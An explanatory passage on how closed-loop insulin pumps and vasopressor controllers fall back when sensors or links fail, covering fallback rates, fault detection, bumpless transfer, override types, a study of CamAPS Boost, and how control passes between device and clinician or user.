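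A preset rate avoids both problems, because someone chose it in advance and it doesn't depend on the last few minutes. For insulin, this is usually the background rate that a user and clinician worked out together. It is safest when the person is asleep, hasn't eaten recently and has little extra insulin on board. It handles meals, exercise and illness badly. It also doesn't counteract earlier doses, so in the example, glucose is still heading for 80 after a return to the background rate.

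A preset rate works less well for vasopressors than for background insulin, because the need for background insulin changes over hours or days, while the need for norepinephrine can change within minutes during an operation. A rate that an anaesthetist chose before heavy bleeding began is likely to be far too low afterwards. The recent rate is a better guide, but it is adequate only until a clinician arrives.

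### Switching to a simpler controller or another sensor

When the sensor still works but the main controller doesn't, the best fallback is usually a simpler controller, because it can still adjust treatment in response to the sensor's readings. The Virginia neural network could be replaced by the predictive controller it imitates, but that controller may need too much computation for a small pump. The pump would more likely fall back to a simple rule, such as delivering background insulin and suspending it when glucose is low.

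Simple rules can also work better than more complex ones when sensor readings are noisy. Felippe and colleagues describe two systems that supported blood pressure during obstetric anaesthesia. DIVA chose between two drugs using fixed rules based on blood pressure and heart rate. Its successor, ADIVA, also sped up or slowed down each dose according to the pressure trend. The median gap between measured and target pressure was 9.5% with DIVA and 13.1% with ADIVA, and pressure oscillated more with ADIVA. They think the added logic amplified noise from the non-invasive pressure sensors. The comparison suggests that a backup controller should ignore short-term trends when readings are noisy, although it didn't test fallback.

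The takeover itself can go wrong if the backup starts with an empty memory. At 180 mg/dL with a target of 110, a simple controller that had no record of earlier doses would compute a correction of

(180 − 110) ÷ 50 = 1.4 units

Those 1.4 units would lower glucose by 70 mg/dL, in addition to the 100 mg/dL drop still to come from the existing 2 units. The person's glucose would then be heading for 10 mg/dL, which can be fatal. To prevent this, the backup needs the same delivery record as the main controller from the start. In practice, this means running both all the time and letting only one control the pump.

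Engineers disagree about whether users should wear a backup glucose sensor. Blauw and colleagues, several of whom worked for companies developing these systems, give three reasons for wearing one. Users may check a sensor against a finger-prick reading only every 12 hours or less often, so a faulty sensor can give the controller wrong readings for a long time. In their experience, a newly inserted sensor takes more than 12 hours to settle, and a second one can cover that period. The second sensor can also take over when the first loses its radio link. The objections are mostly practical, since few people want to wear and replace two sensors.

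Two sensors also create a problem when they disagree. If one reads 180 and the other 80, the average of 130 is probably wrong, and a controller acting on it could give insulin to someone who is already close to a low. Averaging usually reduces large errors, but it can also let a bad reading distort an estimate that would otherwise have been right. Without a third measurement, such as a finger prick, the device often can't determine which sensor is wrong.

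During demanding operations, a catheter in an artery usually measures blood pressure at every heartbeat. Felippe and colleagues suggest an ordinary arm cuff as a backup. The cuff gives a reading only when it inflates, about once a minute in the obstetric studies. Controller settings that keep pressure steady with beat-by-beat readings can make it swing up and down when readings are less frequent, so the controller has to make smaller adjustments after switching to the cuff.

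Backups also work only if the same event doesn't disable both sensors. Shivering, for example, disturbs both arm cuffs and finger-cuff sensors. Finger cuffs are a particularly poor backup during vasopressor treatment, because vasopressors tighten blood vessels and finger cuffs become less reliable when vessels in the hand tighten.

### What insulin pumps do without a sensor

Commercial pumps combine these methods. Omnipod 5 enters its "Automated: Limited" state after the Pod, its wearable pump, has received no sensor values for 20 minutes. In this state, the algorithm compares two background rates every five minutes and delivers the lower one. The manual rate is the one the user has programmed for that time of day, and the adaptive rate is the learned baseline for that Pod.

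Suppose the adaptive rate is 1.0 unit an hour and the user's programme gives 0.8 at night and 1.2 from 6 a.m. In Limited, the pump delivers the lower of the two rates, which is 0.8 units an hour at night and 1.0 in the morning. It does not adjust for actual or predicted glucose. Using the lower rate guards against overdose but allows some high glucose.

If the pump had already paused insulin when the signal disappeared, the pause continues for up to 40 more minutes, making one hour in total, and then delivery resumes at the lower of the two rates. For example, if the last reading was 58 mg/dL at 2 a.m., the pump gives no insulin until 3 a.m. and then restarts, whether or not the person has recovered. The one-hour limit is a compromise, because resuming sooner could lower blood glucose further, while an open-ended pause could let a lost radio signal lead to ketoacidosis.

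Limited mode applies after sensor loss, while a new sensor warms up, and after a certain alarm. This alarm sounds when the system has paused insulin, or delivered the maximum, for a long time with little effect on glucose. According to Omnipod, the sensor may be inaccurate, or insulin may be leaking instead of entering the body. In effect, the system compares the readings with the expected result of its doses, which can catch faults that no check on a single reading would find.

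When the system enters Limited after a long pause in insulin delivery, it raises delivery from zero to the background rate. This is right if the sensor is reading falsely low but wrong if the person's glucose really is low, so Omnipod tells users to check with a blood glucose meter. When the system enters Limited after a long period at maximum delivery, it reduces insulin. This is right if the sensor is reading falsely high but does not help if the insulin is leaking.

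The Limited state ends when sensor values return or warm-up finishes. After the alarm, newer Pods leave the state once the user acknowledges the alarm, while with older Pods the user must first spend at least five minutes in manual mode. A user can also choose manual mode, which delivers the programmed background rate even when it is higher than the adaptive rate.

Control-IQ, which runs on Tandem pumps, follows a simpler rule. It keeps working for up to 20 minutes after losing its connection to the sensor, according to Tandem Diabetes Care's *Using Personal Profiles with Control-IQ Technology*. The pump then delivers the user's programmed rate, up to 3 units an hour, until the connection returns. That cap would limit the harm from a gross programming error in an adult, but it would do little for a small child who needs 0.3 units an hour and whose pump is mistakenly set to 1.0.

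The iLet has no manual mode to revert to because nobody programs background rates or meal ratios into it, according to ADCES, an association of diabetes educators. Beta Bionics' *iLet Bionic Pancreas System User Guide* describes a fallback called BG-run mode, in which the pump keeps giving the background doses it most recently learned and the user enters finger-prick readings when asked. If a reading is high, the device adds a correction dose. If it is low, the device stops all insulin for an hour, or until the user enters a reading that isn't low. Users can still announce meals, but the device can't adjust insulin afterwards as it normally would.

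BG-run mode therefore still has feedback, because the user enters meter readings a few times a day in place of the sensor's. If the user stops entering readings, the device eventually suspends insulin. The mode is also limited to 48 hours during the first week of use and 72 hours after that. When the limit expires, the device stops all insulin and can restart it only with a working sensor. Until then, the user must switch to another treatment, usually injections.

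| System | When it changes mode | What it delivers without the sensor | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omnipod 5 | After 20 minutes | The lower of the programmed and learned background rates | Lasts until the signal returns |
| Control-IQ | After 20 minutes | The programmed background rate | 3 units an hour |
| twiist | Within 30 minutes, once data have been missing for more than 15 | Insulin under manual settings | Automation resumes when data return |
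| iLet | While the sensor is offline | The last learned background dose, plus corrections for entered readings | 48 or 72 hours, then no insulin |

The twiist entry comes from a comparison of pumps by ADCES (2026). The devices all act on about the same timescale, but they differ in what happens if nobody responds. Omnipod 5 and Control-IQ can keep giving background insulin through the night, as ordinary pumps did for decades before sensors existed. The iLet gives insulin only if it has fresh readings. This protects against a wrong learned rate, but insulin eventually stops completely if the person doesn't wake up to provide them. Requiring readings is reasonable because the device has no human-chosen rate to check against. The complete stop is harder to defend, though a clear deadline at least pushes the user to arrange an alternative.

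### When the fallback rate is learned or out of date

A fallback rate is useful only if it is roughly right when automatic control fails, and by then nobody may have checked it for months.

Programmed rates go out of date when users neglect them. Omnipod tells users that changing the manual programme has no effect on the algorithm in automated mode, so someone who spends all year in that mode has little reason to keep the programme current, even though Limited uses it. If a teenager's programme still gives 0.6 units an hour but the adaptive rate has grown to 1.1, the pump delivers 0.6 in Limited. Over an eight-hour night, that is 4 units less than the learned background rate would have given. A programme that is too high after weight loss is less of a problem, because Limited uses the lower of the two rates, which is then the adaptive one.

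Learned rates update automatically, but the fault that causes the fallback can also distort them. If an Omnipod 5 user's sensor reads too high for several days, the controller gives too much insulin, and that insulin becomes part of the delivery history. The next Pod may then start with a higher baseline, so if the sensor later stops working, the comparison will use a learned rate inflated partly by the sensor's own errors.

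Omnipod 5 also bases the maximum insulin its algorithm may deliver automatically on the user's recent total daily insulin. Users can't set this maximum, and the "Max Basal" setting in manual mode doesn't affect it. Inflated totals can therefore raise both the baseline and the maximum that is supposed to limit it.

The iLet learns faster, so one unusual day affects its doses more. According to Beta Bionics' clinician guide, *iLet Bionic Pancreas System*, the device sets background doses from the previous 24 hours of glucose readings and the current level and trend. The user guide warns that prolonged high glucose can make the iLet temporarily more aggressive and lead to a low later. Suppose a leaking tube keeps someone's glucose high all afternoon, they replace the tube, and then the sensor fails. The last learned doses may reflect the hours when insulin was leaking, but the person now receives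 the full dose. The required finger-prick tests are the main protection in this situation.

Omnipod's lower-of-two rule works best when the two rates come from different evidence, so that one mistake doesn't affect both. On a person's first Pod, the system has no delivery history, so it estimates the adaptive rate from the manual programme, and an error in the programme affects both rates. Omnipod compensates with an extra limit on what the first Pod's automatic adjustments can deliver. At the next Pod change, the system switches to real delivery history if it has at least 48 hours of it.

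Letting learned estimates expire also helps. After 30 days or more without a Pod, Omnipod 5 discards its old estimate and starts again from the manual programme. The iLet's shorter limit in the first week also makes sense, because a rate learned over two days should be trusted less than one learned over a month. A designer could also have the system save a learned rate only after a period when the sensor agreed with finger-prick readings, and fall back to that saved rate instead of the newest one.

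This problem is more obvious with a reinforcement-learning policy, which may contain no background rate to fall back on when the readings disappear. The designers have to provide a separate rate and keep it up to date, even though part of the method's appeal was that nobody would need to tune such numbers.

### Detecting bad data and giving up control in steps

A device can easily detect missing data by counting the minutes since the last reading. Wrong data is harder to detect because it can look normal. Felippe and colleagues divide the threats into artefact, drift and delay, and each needs a different check.

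An artefact is a brief false reading. When a nurse flushes an arterial line, the displayed pressure may jump from 70 to 190 mmHg in a second, and a controller that acted on this would cut the vasopressor. Range and slope checks reject values that the body can't produce or can't reach that quickly. Many systems also wait to see whether an odd value persists. However, pressure also falls steeply in a sudden haemorrhage, so a longer wait rejects more artefacts but delays treatment of a real emergency.

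This trade-off is easier with insulin. A controller can pause insulin at once on a suspicious low reading and ask for confirmation before it acts on a suspicious high one. Blauw and colleagues note that pressure on a glucose sensor, for example from sleeping on it, can lower its readings for 15 to 30 minutes. Pausing insulin for that long is usually harmless. With a vasopressor, acting on a false reading is risky whether the reading is too high or too low.

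Drift is a slow, steady error that passes the range and slope checks. If the transducer that measures arterial pressure slips 10 cm below the level of the heart, every reading rises by about 7 mmHg, and the controller holds the pressure steady at the wrong value. The most direct way to detect drift is to compare the reading with an independent measurement, such as a cuff reading for blood pressure or a finger prick for glucose.

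A reading may be several minutes old by the time it passes through the monitor, a filter and a network link and reaches the controller. If each reading includes the time it was taken, the controller can reject those that are too old. Without these timestamps, the system can go on treating the patient's condition as it was several minutes ago, and because readings keep arriving, there is no gap in the data to trigger a fallback.

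Commands can become outdated, just as readings can. If the link between controller and pump fails, the pump may keep running at the last rate it received, and a fallback rule in the controller cannot change that rate. Felippe and colleagues recommend a watchdog, a timer that triggers the fallback when regular messages stop arriving. This works only if the fallback runs on the pump. Omnipod 5 largely avoids the problem because its algorithm runs on the Pod, so automated delivery continues when the user's phone is out of range.

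The controller also needs confirmation of how much insulin the pump delivered. Suppose it commands 2 units and the link drops before the pump replies. Insulin on board could be 2 units or none, a difference of 100 mg/dL in the example person's eventual glucose level. Blauw and colleagues recommend that the system query the pump, and that closed-loop control stop if communication remains unreliable.

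Some delivery failures take a long time to detect. According to Beta Bionics' *iLet Bionic Pancreas System Quick Reference Guide*, the device typically takes about two and a half to three hours to detect a blocked tube when delivering 1 unit an hour. At 0.1 units an hour, a plausible rate for a small child, it takes 25 to 29 hours, because detection depends on how much undelivered insulin has built up. Until then, the device behaves as if it were delivering insulin, although treatment has stopped. Watching for doses that don't lower glucose, as Omnipod 5 does, could reveal the blockage much sooner.

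When the signal is poor but not lost, cutting straight from full automation to none wastes what information remains. Felippe and colleagues recommend linking the controller's aggressiveness to signal confidence and forcing it into more conservative modes as quality or delay gets worse. For a norepinephrine controller, the steps might look like this:

1. With a clean arterial signal, the controller adjusts the infusion freely within its dose limits.
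2. With a noisy signal, it makes smaller changes and ignores short-term trends.
3. If the arterial signal fails but the cuff works, it makes at most one small change per cuff reading.
4. If two cuff readings in a row are missing, it holds the recent average rate and calls a clinician.

This particular sequence of steps is invented, though the alert after two missing readings follows the review's advice for cuff-based systems. The patient keeps as much feedback control as the data can support, and staff may get some warning before they have to take over. However, each extra mode needs its own testing and gives staff another state to recognise. Evidence for stepwise designs is also limited. Felippe and colleagues recommend these measures in a narrative review, and they complain that studies report signal dropouts, communication failures and overrides far less fully than blood-pressure results.

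Restoring automatic control needs stricter conditions than reducing it. If the controller regained full authority at the first clean reading, a signal fluctuating around the quality threshold would make it switch back and forth every few seconds, changing the dosing rule each time. Requiring several minutes of good data first would prevent most of this switching, but would keep the system in the cautious mode a little longer.

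## How does control pass from the machine to a person and back?

The last step in that sequence, calling a clinician, begins a handoff. The clinician, who was busy with something else, has to work out what the device has been doing, treat the patient and eventually give control back. Patients can be harmed at any of these stages, even with a well-chosen fallback rate.

### From detection to manual treatment

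The most obvious reason for a device to call for a person is missing data, but another is that the treatment isn't working. *Closed-Loop Control for Fluid Resuscitation* (Gholami, Haddad and colleagues, 2021) recommends that a system giving intravenous fluid alert the clinician to take over when the patient doesn't respond as expected, much as an autopilot alerts a pilot.

The MiniMed 670G, an older insulin pump from Medtronic, used fixed thresholds to decide when to hand control back to the user. It left automatic mode when glucose had been above 300 mg/dL for an hour or above 250 for three hours. It also left after spending four hours at its highest automatic rate, or two and a half hours at its lowest, and then an hour and a half at a "safe" background rate. *Fast Acting Insulin Aspart Compared with Insulin Aspart*, a crossover study of two insulins in this pump, recorded 1,194 exits from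 automatic mode. The thresholds caused 697 of them (58%), and users caused 180 (15%) by switching off automatic mode or suspending the pump. The remaining 317 had no identified cause.

So the device initiated most of the explained handoffs, often at a bad moment for the user. Someone who is awake with a glucose of 300 can look for a forgotten meal dose or a leaking tube. If they are asleep, the pump stops adjusting insulin while their glucose is very high. The unexplained quarter of handoffs is also a concern, because users are unlikely to fix a fault that can't be identified from the pump's records. FDA recommends that devices log every mode switch, user input and clinician intervention so that investigators can reconstruct what happened.

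Once the device has raised an alarm, the person needs enough time to act:

time before harm > time to notice + time to reach the device + time to understand + time to act + time for the treatment to work

Suppose a norepinephrine controller has reached its maximum rate and the patient's blood pressure is still falling by 2 mmHg a minute. Pressure is now 70 mmHg, and harm becomes likely at 55 mmHg, which leaves 7.5 minutes. If a clinician takes 3.5 minutes to notice, arrive, understand the problem and change the treatment, and the drug takes another 4 minutes to work, the response uses all of that time. If the device doesn't alert the clinician until pressure reaches 65 mmHg, only 5 minutes remain. FDA therefore recommends warning users as the device approaches its limits, for example when delivery has stayed at the maximum for longer than expected without reaching the target.

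Designers often have to guess how long a person will take to assume control. Felippe and colleagues found that blood-pressure studies frequently describe takeover delays without measuring them. They recommend that hospitals decide beforehand who watches the system, what triggers a manual takeover and how staff record it. Those records would help people find faults, and would also help if engineers later used overrides to train a controller.

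### What the person taking over needs to know

FDA uses the term "exit criteria" for the information that a device gives the user when an automatic mode is ending. For a drug-delivery device, its recommendations amount to:

- how much drug the patient has recently received
- the recent history of their vital signs
- why the mode changed
- which mode the device is in now
- how to fix the problem.

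At 2:10 a.m., an insulin pump might display: "Automatic control off. No sensor signal for 20 minutes. Last glucose 168, rising. 1.9 units still active. Now giving 0.8 units an hour. Move the phone closer or replace the sensor." This is a lot to read when half asleep, but leaving out any of it could change the treatment. Without the figure for active insulin, for example, the user might take more insulin for high glucose that earlier doses are already bringing down.

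Recent insulin doses also matter when treating low glucose. A UK hospital guideline, *Using technology to support diabetes care in hospital*, recommends 15 g of fast-acting carbohydrate for a pump user with low glucose. *Training and Support for Hybrid Closed-Loop Therapy* says that as little as 4 g can sometimes be enough for a mild low in automatic mode, because the system has often withheld insulin for some time. A user who can see that the pump has given no insulin for an hour can reasonably start with less than 15 g.

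A patient can deteriorate while their readings stay steady, because the controller may be compensating. For example, a controller might triple a norepinephrine infusion from 5 to 15 mL/h over 40 minutes while blood pressure stays at 70 mmHg. A clinician who takes over and looks only at the pressure will think the patient is stable, although the patient may be bleeding. FDA warns that automatic adjustments can mask deterioration in this way, since the pressure never changes enough to set off the alarm. The display therefore needs to show trends in both the dose and the reading.

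The person also needs to know what the device is still delivering. If an anaesthetist injects a vasopressor by hand while the pump keeps infusing at a held rate, the patient receives both doses. The device should make that rate obvious and easy to change. FDA recommends that a fallback mode never impede the user's ability to take over safely.

### The missing record

"Entrance criteria" are the information that a device requires before automatic control starts. When a person has been treating the patient by hand, the most important information is what treatment that person gave.

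Suppose a user's glucose is 200 mg/dL, the target is 100, and each unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50, so the user needs 2 units. While the pump is in manual mode, they inject 1.5 units with a pen, then switch automation back on.

- A controller with a record of the injection adds 0.5 units, and glucose heads for 200 − (2 × 50) = 100 mg/dL.
- A controller without that record adds 2 units, and glucose heads for 200 − (3.5 × 50) = 25 mg/dL.

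At 25 mg/dL a person may have a seizure or lose consciousness. A real controller would spread its 2 units over several cycles and cut back as glucose fell, so glucose would probably not drop as far. But much of the excess insulin could be in the body before the sensor showed a steep fall.

The size of the error depends on how much unrecorded insulin is still active:

final glucose = target − (effect per unit × unrecorded active insulin)

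Right after the injection, that gives 100 − (50 × 1.5) = 25. If the user waits until half of the injected insulin has acted, it gives 100 − (50 × 0.75) = 62.5, which is still low but much less dangerous. Waiting helps because the sensor reading gradually reflects the injection's effect. Medtronic tells users of its MiniMed 780G not to use automatic mode for a period after an injection by syringe or pen, because the system doesn't count that insulin. Medtronic leaves the length of the wait to a healthcare professional.

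*t:slim X2 Insulin Pump with Control-IQ+ Technology*, a safety page from another manufacturer, Tandem, tells users not to inject insulin while using the pump, because the system may then deliver too much. It also tells them always to be prepared to inject if delivery stops. Users can safely follow both instructions only if they remember the injection when the pump restarts. The prompt FDA recommends at that moment (for example, "Have you taken any insulin since 9 p.m.?") would be safer than a warning in a manual.

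Hospital staff can often avoid the problem by giving any supplemental insulin through the patient's pump, which records it automatically. *An international position statement on practical approaches for inpatient continuous glucose monitoring* recommends this method.

An insulin pump can also lose its own record of recent doses. After a static shock resets the 780G's software, automatic mode may be unavailable for five hours while the pump updates its estimate of active insulin, according to Medtronic. By then, most insulin from before the reset will have acted. The wait is inconvenient, but it avoids relying on the user's memory of those doses. On first use, the same system needs a 48-hour warm-up, starting at midnight, before automatic mode is available, according to MiniMed's *SmartGuard technology*.

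Food can go unrecorded too. When someone eats sugar to treat low glucose, their glucose rises, and a controller with no record of the sugar may respond with more insulin. *The use of technology in diabetes in pregnancy*, an Italian position statement, notes that Control-IQ doesn't recognise treatments for low glucose. DBLG1, another commercial algorithm, suggests an amount of carbohydrate when it predicts low glucose within 15 minutes and allows for it in later insulin doses. This design is better, but it still depends on the person eating what the device suggested.

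### Restarting without a jump in the dose

A controller with a full record of treatment can still restart badly if its internal calculations are out of date. Integrator windup, described earlier for a pump running at its maximum, can also happen while a person sets the dose.

Take a simplified PID controller for blood pressure, without the derivative term:

infusion rate = K₁ × *e* + K₂ × *S*

Here *e* is how far pressure is below target and *S* is the accumulated past error. In this example, K₁ is 1 and K₂ is 0.1, with the rate in mL/h, pressure in mmHg and time in minutes. Before the trouble starts, pressure is on target and *S* is 100, so the pump runs at 10 mL/h.

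Now the sensor cable comes loose, leaving a frozen reading 10 mmHg below target. A nurse adjusts the infusion by hand for 20 minutes. If the software keeps accumulating error from the frozen reading, *S* rises by 10 × 20 = 200, to 300. When the nurse reconnects the cable, pressure is 2 mmHg below target and the pump is running at 12 mL/h. If automatic control resumes at this point, the new rate is

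(1 × 2) + (0.1 × 300) = 32 mL/h

That is nearly three times the rate that was keeping the patient stable. Felippe and colleagues warn that windup can occur both when a pump reaches its limits and when the signal drops out. The usual protection is to stop adding to *S* whenever the pump isn't following the controller's commands.

Bumpless transfer goes further by choosing a value of *S* that makes the controller's first command equal to the rate already in force:

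*S* = (rate in force − K₁ × *e*) ÷ K₂ = (12 − 2) ÷ 0.1 = 100

The controller then starts at 12 mL/h, the rate the nurse had set. If pressure stays 2 mmHg low for another five minutes, *S* grows to 110 and the rate rises only to 13 mL/h.

Bumpless transfer prevents a jump in the pump rate, but the rate may still be wrong. If the nurse had raised the infusion to 40 mL/h during a bleed that has since stopped, the controller would still start from 40. Bumpless transfer also does not account for drugs given by another route. In the insulin example, a pump could resume smoothly from its background rate and still drive glucose towards 25, because that rate does not reflect the pen injection. To restart safely, the controller needs the treatment record as well as a smooth first command.

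### Restarting a controller with hidden memory

The formula for *S* works because an engineer knows what *S* means and can solve for it. Some neural networks carry a set of numbers from one step to the next as a memory of what has happened:

new memory = F(old memory, latest reading, latest dose)

next dose = G(new memory)

F and G are functions the network learned in training. The memory might hold hundreds of numbers, none with a clear meaning. Many different memories could produce a first dose of 12 mL/h but quite different doses ten minutes later, so matching the first dose doesn't show that the memory is right.

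Engineers can instead keep the network running during manual control, with its output disconnected from the pump. Its inputs must include the doses the person gave. If the software enters the network's own unused doses, the network's memory will reflect a treatment the patient never received. This approach is also risky if the training data contained only doses from automatic control, because a nurse's pattern of dosing may differ from the patterns in that data.

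Another approach is to clear the network's memory and replay the log of readings and doses through it just before it takes over. Eight hours of insulin treatment is 96 five-minute steps, so this takes little computation. But the log may have a gap where the sensor failed. If so, the device should probably collect new readings for a while before it resumes.

For medical treatment, a network without hidden memory is often the most attractive option. At every step it can receive a fixed window of recent readings and doses, so everything it uses from the past is visible. If the user took 1.5 units by pen an hour ago, the software can insert that dose at the right place in the window. But the network can't use anything older than the window, which may matter for slow changes such as an illness.

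Engineers can also blend the old and new commands:

rate = (1 − *a*) × manual rate + *a* × network's rate

with *a* rising from 0 to 1 over, say, half an hour. If the manual rate is 12 and the network's output is 32, the pump runs at 22 after 15 minutes. This prevents a sudden jump whatever the network contains, but the pump still reaches 32 in the end. Blending mainly gives someone time to spot the disagreement. It would be better to compare the two rates before the transfer and require a clinician's decision if they are far apart.

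### Kinds of override

People often want to change what the controller is doing without taking over completely.

| Override | What the person changes | What the controller does afterwards | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | Ends automatic control or delivery | Nothing until someone restarts it | A forgotten restart |
| Changed target | The value to aim for | Keeps adjusting | Too slow in an emergency |
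| Single manual dose | Adds one dose | Keeps adjusting | Treating the same high twice |
| Temporary intensification | How strongly the controller responds | Keeps adjusting | Amplifying a false high reading |
| Veto before action | Whether a proposed dose goes ahead | Waits for an answer, or proceeds unless someone objects | Delay, or approval without checking |

Stopping the machine completely is the simplest override, but it may not be enough. The UK hospital guideline warns against treating low glucose only by suspending the insulin pump, because this works too slowly and the person needs sugar. If a patient is unconscious and the low persists after standard treatment, staff should remove the pump and its cannula, the small tube under the skin. Once glucose is normal, they have to restart insulin to prevent ketoacidosis, using the pump if the patient is alert and able to manage it, or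 another method if not.

Blauw and colleagues recommend that control stop automatically for maintenance, such as replacing a sensor or an insulin cartridge, and then either restart by itself or prompt the patient to restart it. A prompt is better if the patient may have taken insulin in the meantime, but an automatic restart is better for a two-minute cartridge change that people are likely to forget about.

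**Changing the target** keeps the feedback running, so it is the best choice in many foreseeable situations. Control-IQ's activity mode raises the target to about 150 mg/dL, and the MiniMed system has a temporary target at the same level. DBLG1's physical activity mode raises both its target and its threshold for low glucose by 70 mg/dL, while the milder "ZEN" mode raises the target by 10 to 40 mg/dL for one to eight hours. The inpatient position statement suggests similar settings for hospital patients who aren't eating or are at risk of low glucose. A higher target doesn't remove insulin already delivered, so someone going for a run needs to set it well beforehand.

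The person can also use the target to correct for a fault that the controller can't detect. Paracetamol can falsely raise readings from the 780G's sensor, and Medtronic tells users who take it to set a temporary target for up to eight hours. Suppose the drug adds 40 mg/dL to the reading. With a target of 100, the controller would hold true glucose at about 60, but with a target of 150 it would hold it at about 110. Users should also calculate meal and correction doses from finger-prick readings during this time, because raising the target doesn't correct a dose calculated from a false reading.

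**A single manual dose** can conflict with what the controller has already done. The user in the earlier example is at 200 mg/dL and needs 2 units, but the controller delivered one of them in the last half hour and it hasn't acted yet. If the user gets impatient and adds a full 2 units, glucose will fall toward 200 − (3 × 50) = 50 mg/dL. *Training and Support for Hybrid Closed-Loop Therapy* says that adding a manual correction to the algorithm's own is likely to cause low glucose, and recommends first reviewing what the system has delivered. The pump records manual doses given through it.

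**A veto** lets a person block an action before it happens instead of intervening afterward. Felippe and colleagues describe designs in which the clinician must confirm each change to a blood-pressure drug. Such designs reduce some risks of automation but bring back the delay and workload that automation was meant to remove. For an insulin pump with a five-minute cycle, confirming every command would require 288 decisions a day.

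Vetoes make more sense for large, infrequent doses. When a network detects a meal and proposes several units of insulin, the pump could ask whether the person has eaten. The designer must then decide what happens if nobody answers. Tandem's pump gives users ten seconds to cancel a dose they have requested before delivery begins. That default suits a requested dose, but one the machine proposes while the person is asleep should probably wait for approval, or be much smaller if nobody answers.

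### Temporary intensification: the Cambridge study

Automatic systems sometimes give too little insulin during illness, before menstruation or after a high-fat meal, because their safety limits restrict the dose. The CamAPS FX app, which uses the University of Cambridge's algorithm, has a mode called Boost for these occasions. Boost increases insulin delivery by about 35% for a period the user chooses, and it turns off once glucose reaches the target. A companion mode, Ease off, raises the target, reduces delivery and stops insulin when glucose is below 126 mg/dL.

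Unlike a manual correction, which delivers its full dose at once, Boost adds insulin gradually. If the algorithm would have given 2 units over the next hour and a half, Boost raises that to 2.7. The algorithm adjusts delivery every 8 to 12 minutes, so it can cut back the extra 0.7 units if glucose falls early, which would be impossible if they had been given as a single injection.

*Safety of User-Initiated Intensification of Insulin Delivery Using Cambridge Hybrid Closed-Loop Algorithm* (Ware, Wilinska and colleagues, 2022) examined whether Boost leads to more low glucose. The researchers looked back at eight weeks of home data from 143 people in four randomised trials, none of which had assigned people to use Boost or not. They compared days with at least 30 minutes of Boost against days with none, and kept only participants who had at least ten of each. This left 76 people aged 1 to 80,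 with 1,785 Boost days and 2,148 days without Boost. On a typical Boost day, Boost ran for 103 minutes.

| | Boost days | Days without Boost |
|---|---|---|
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 3.18% | 3.28% |
| Time below 54 mg/dL | 0.60% | 0.57% |
| Time in range, 70–180 mg/dL | 69.1% | 78.6% |
| Time above 300 mg/dL | 2.37% | 0.98% |
| Mean glucose (mg/dL) | 153.3 | 138.9 |

The differences in low glucose were tiny and not statistically significant. For time below 70 mg/dL, the 95% confidence interval ran from about four minutes a day less on Boost days to one minute more. People spent over two hours less in range on Boost days. Ware and colleagues reasonably attribute this to people turning the mode on because their glucose was already high, although the trials didn't record anyone's reasons.

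Ware and colleagues conclude that Boost is safe in all age groups, which is a stronger claim than the study design supports. People used Boost in response to high glucose, and a day with higher glucose would normally have fewer lows. Equal time below range could therefore mean that Boost had no effect, or that it added lows to days that would otherwise have had fewer. The study also counted by calendar day, so a low at 2 a.m. after Boost at 11 p.m. counts towards the next day. The researchers acknowledge that they may have underestimated delayed lows and that they can't say whether Boost lowers glucose effectively. The ten-day rule could also have removed people who tried Boost a few times, had a bad experience and stopped.

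Still, 1,785 days of unsupervised use without a visible rise in lows is encouraging, especially as the sample included 24 children under eight. A stronger trial would randomise each press of the button, so that half activate Boost and half leave delivery unchanged, and count lows over the next six hours.

Intensification has a weakness that averages don't show. If the sensor reads falsely high, Boost adds insulin to a dose that was already too large. If the tube is leaking, the extra insulin leaks out while the user waits for it to work. Boost is meant for use during illness only if the user has no significant ketones, the acids that cause ketoacidosis, so it is sensible to check for them before pressing the button.

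### Who may override, and should limits apply to them too?

An anaesthetised patient can't override the machine, but an adult with diabetes may have to if no one else in the house is awake. FDA recommends that manufacturers establish whether physicians, nurses, patients or other caregivers will operate the device, and whether patients can change the target.

Handing over control is hardest when the person wearing the device doesn't manage it, as with young children. Tandem says the pump's security PIN should always be on for these wearers when a caregiver isn't using the pump, and that caregivers should turn off the quick-dose button. These settings prevent a toddler from delivering insulin by pressing the screen, but they may also prevent a teacher who finds the child pale and shaking from operating the pump.

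A better arrangement would set permissions by the risk of each action. Anyone nearby could pause insulin briefly, but adding insulin would require the PIN. On a ventilator, a bystander should be able to return the machine to fixed breaths but not to stop ventilation.

One reason to limit the person's own doses is that people make slips that controllers don't. A misplaced decimal point turns 1.5 units into 15, enough to lower the example user's glucose by 750 mg/dL, which is far more than anyone could survive untreated. A hard limit on such doses has almost no downside. Limits that override a person's judgement are harder to justify, because the person may know things the system doesn't. The MiniMed system's Safe Meal Bolus feature forecasts glucose for four hours after each meal dose and slightly reduces the dose if it predicts a low. The forecast includes insulin still active from earlier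 doses, which people often forget, but not food they plan to eat and haven't entered, such as dessert.

If users notice that the pump regularly gives less than they wanted, some will enter 70 g of carbohydrate for a 60 g meal to get the full dose. The pump then has a false record of the meal, and its next forecast is worse. A better design would show the reduction and the reason for it, and let the user restore the original dose within a hard maximum. That maximum should usually be higher than the controller's own limit, since people override partly to deal with emergencies outside the controller's normal range. An anaesthetist treating sudden bleeding may need far more vasopressor than any automatic mode should give on its own.

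### How mode confusion arises

A person can make a sensible decision and still cause harm if they are wrong about which mode the device is in. They may wait for the device to make a correction when automation is off, or add a full correction to one the device is already making. Blauw and colleagues say that it must be very clear to the patient whether automatic control is working.

The names of modes can make this harder. MiniMed explains that Manual Mode on the 770G, another Medtronic pump, is the pump's state whenever it isn't in Auto Mode. Users don't turn it on or off in a menu. They can therefore end up in manual mode without choosing it, and the 670G's hundreds of automatic exits suggest that this happens often. *A heuristics matrix for evaluating the learnability of safety critical medical systems*, which uses the 770G as a case study, points out that manual mode also has several variants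 that work with a glucose sensor. Users can't tell from the word "manual" alone which of the pump's sensor-based functions are still running.

People can also know the mode but misunderstand what it does. For someone who still has lows in Control-IQ's exercise mode, the pregnancy position statement suggests a personal profile with the background rate cut by 30% to 50%. On the MiniMed system, the same change would do nothing in automatic mode, because manual background rates don't affect automatic delivery. A user who switched from Control-IQ to MiniMed could cut the rate before a long walk and wrongly believe they had reduced their insulin.

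Control-IQ's Sleep Mode can also cause mistakes. It aims for a narrower range and turns off automatic correction doses, so the same statement suggests using it after treating a low, to stop the pump from overreacting to the sugar. But a relative or nurse could easily misread the screen when someone who is awake is in Sleep Mode. And if the user forgets to leave the mode, the pump won't give an automatic correction dose after lunch.

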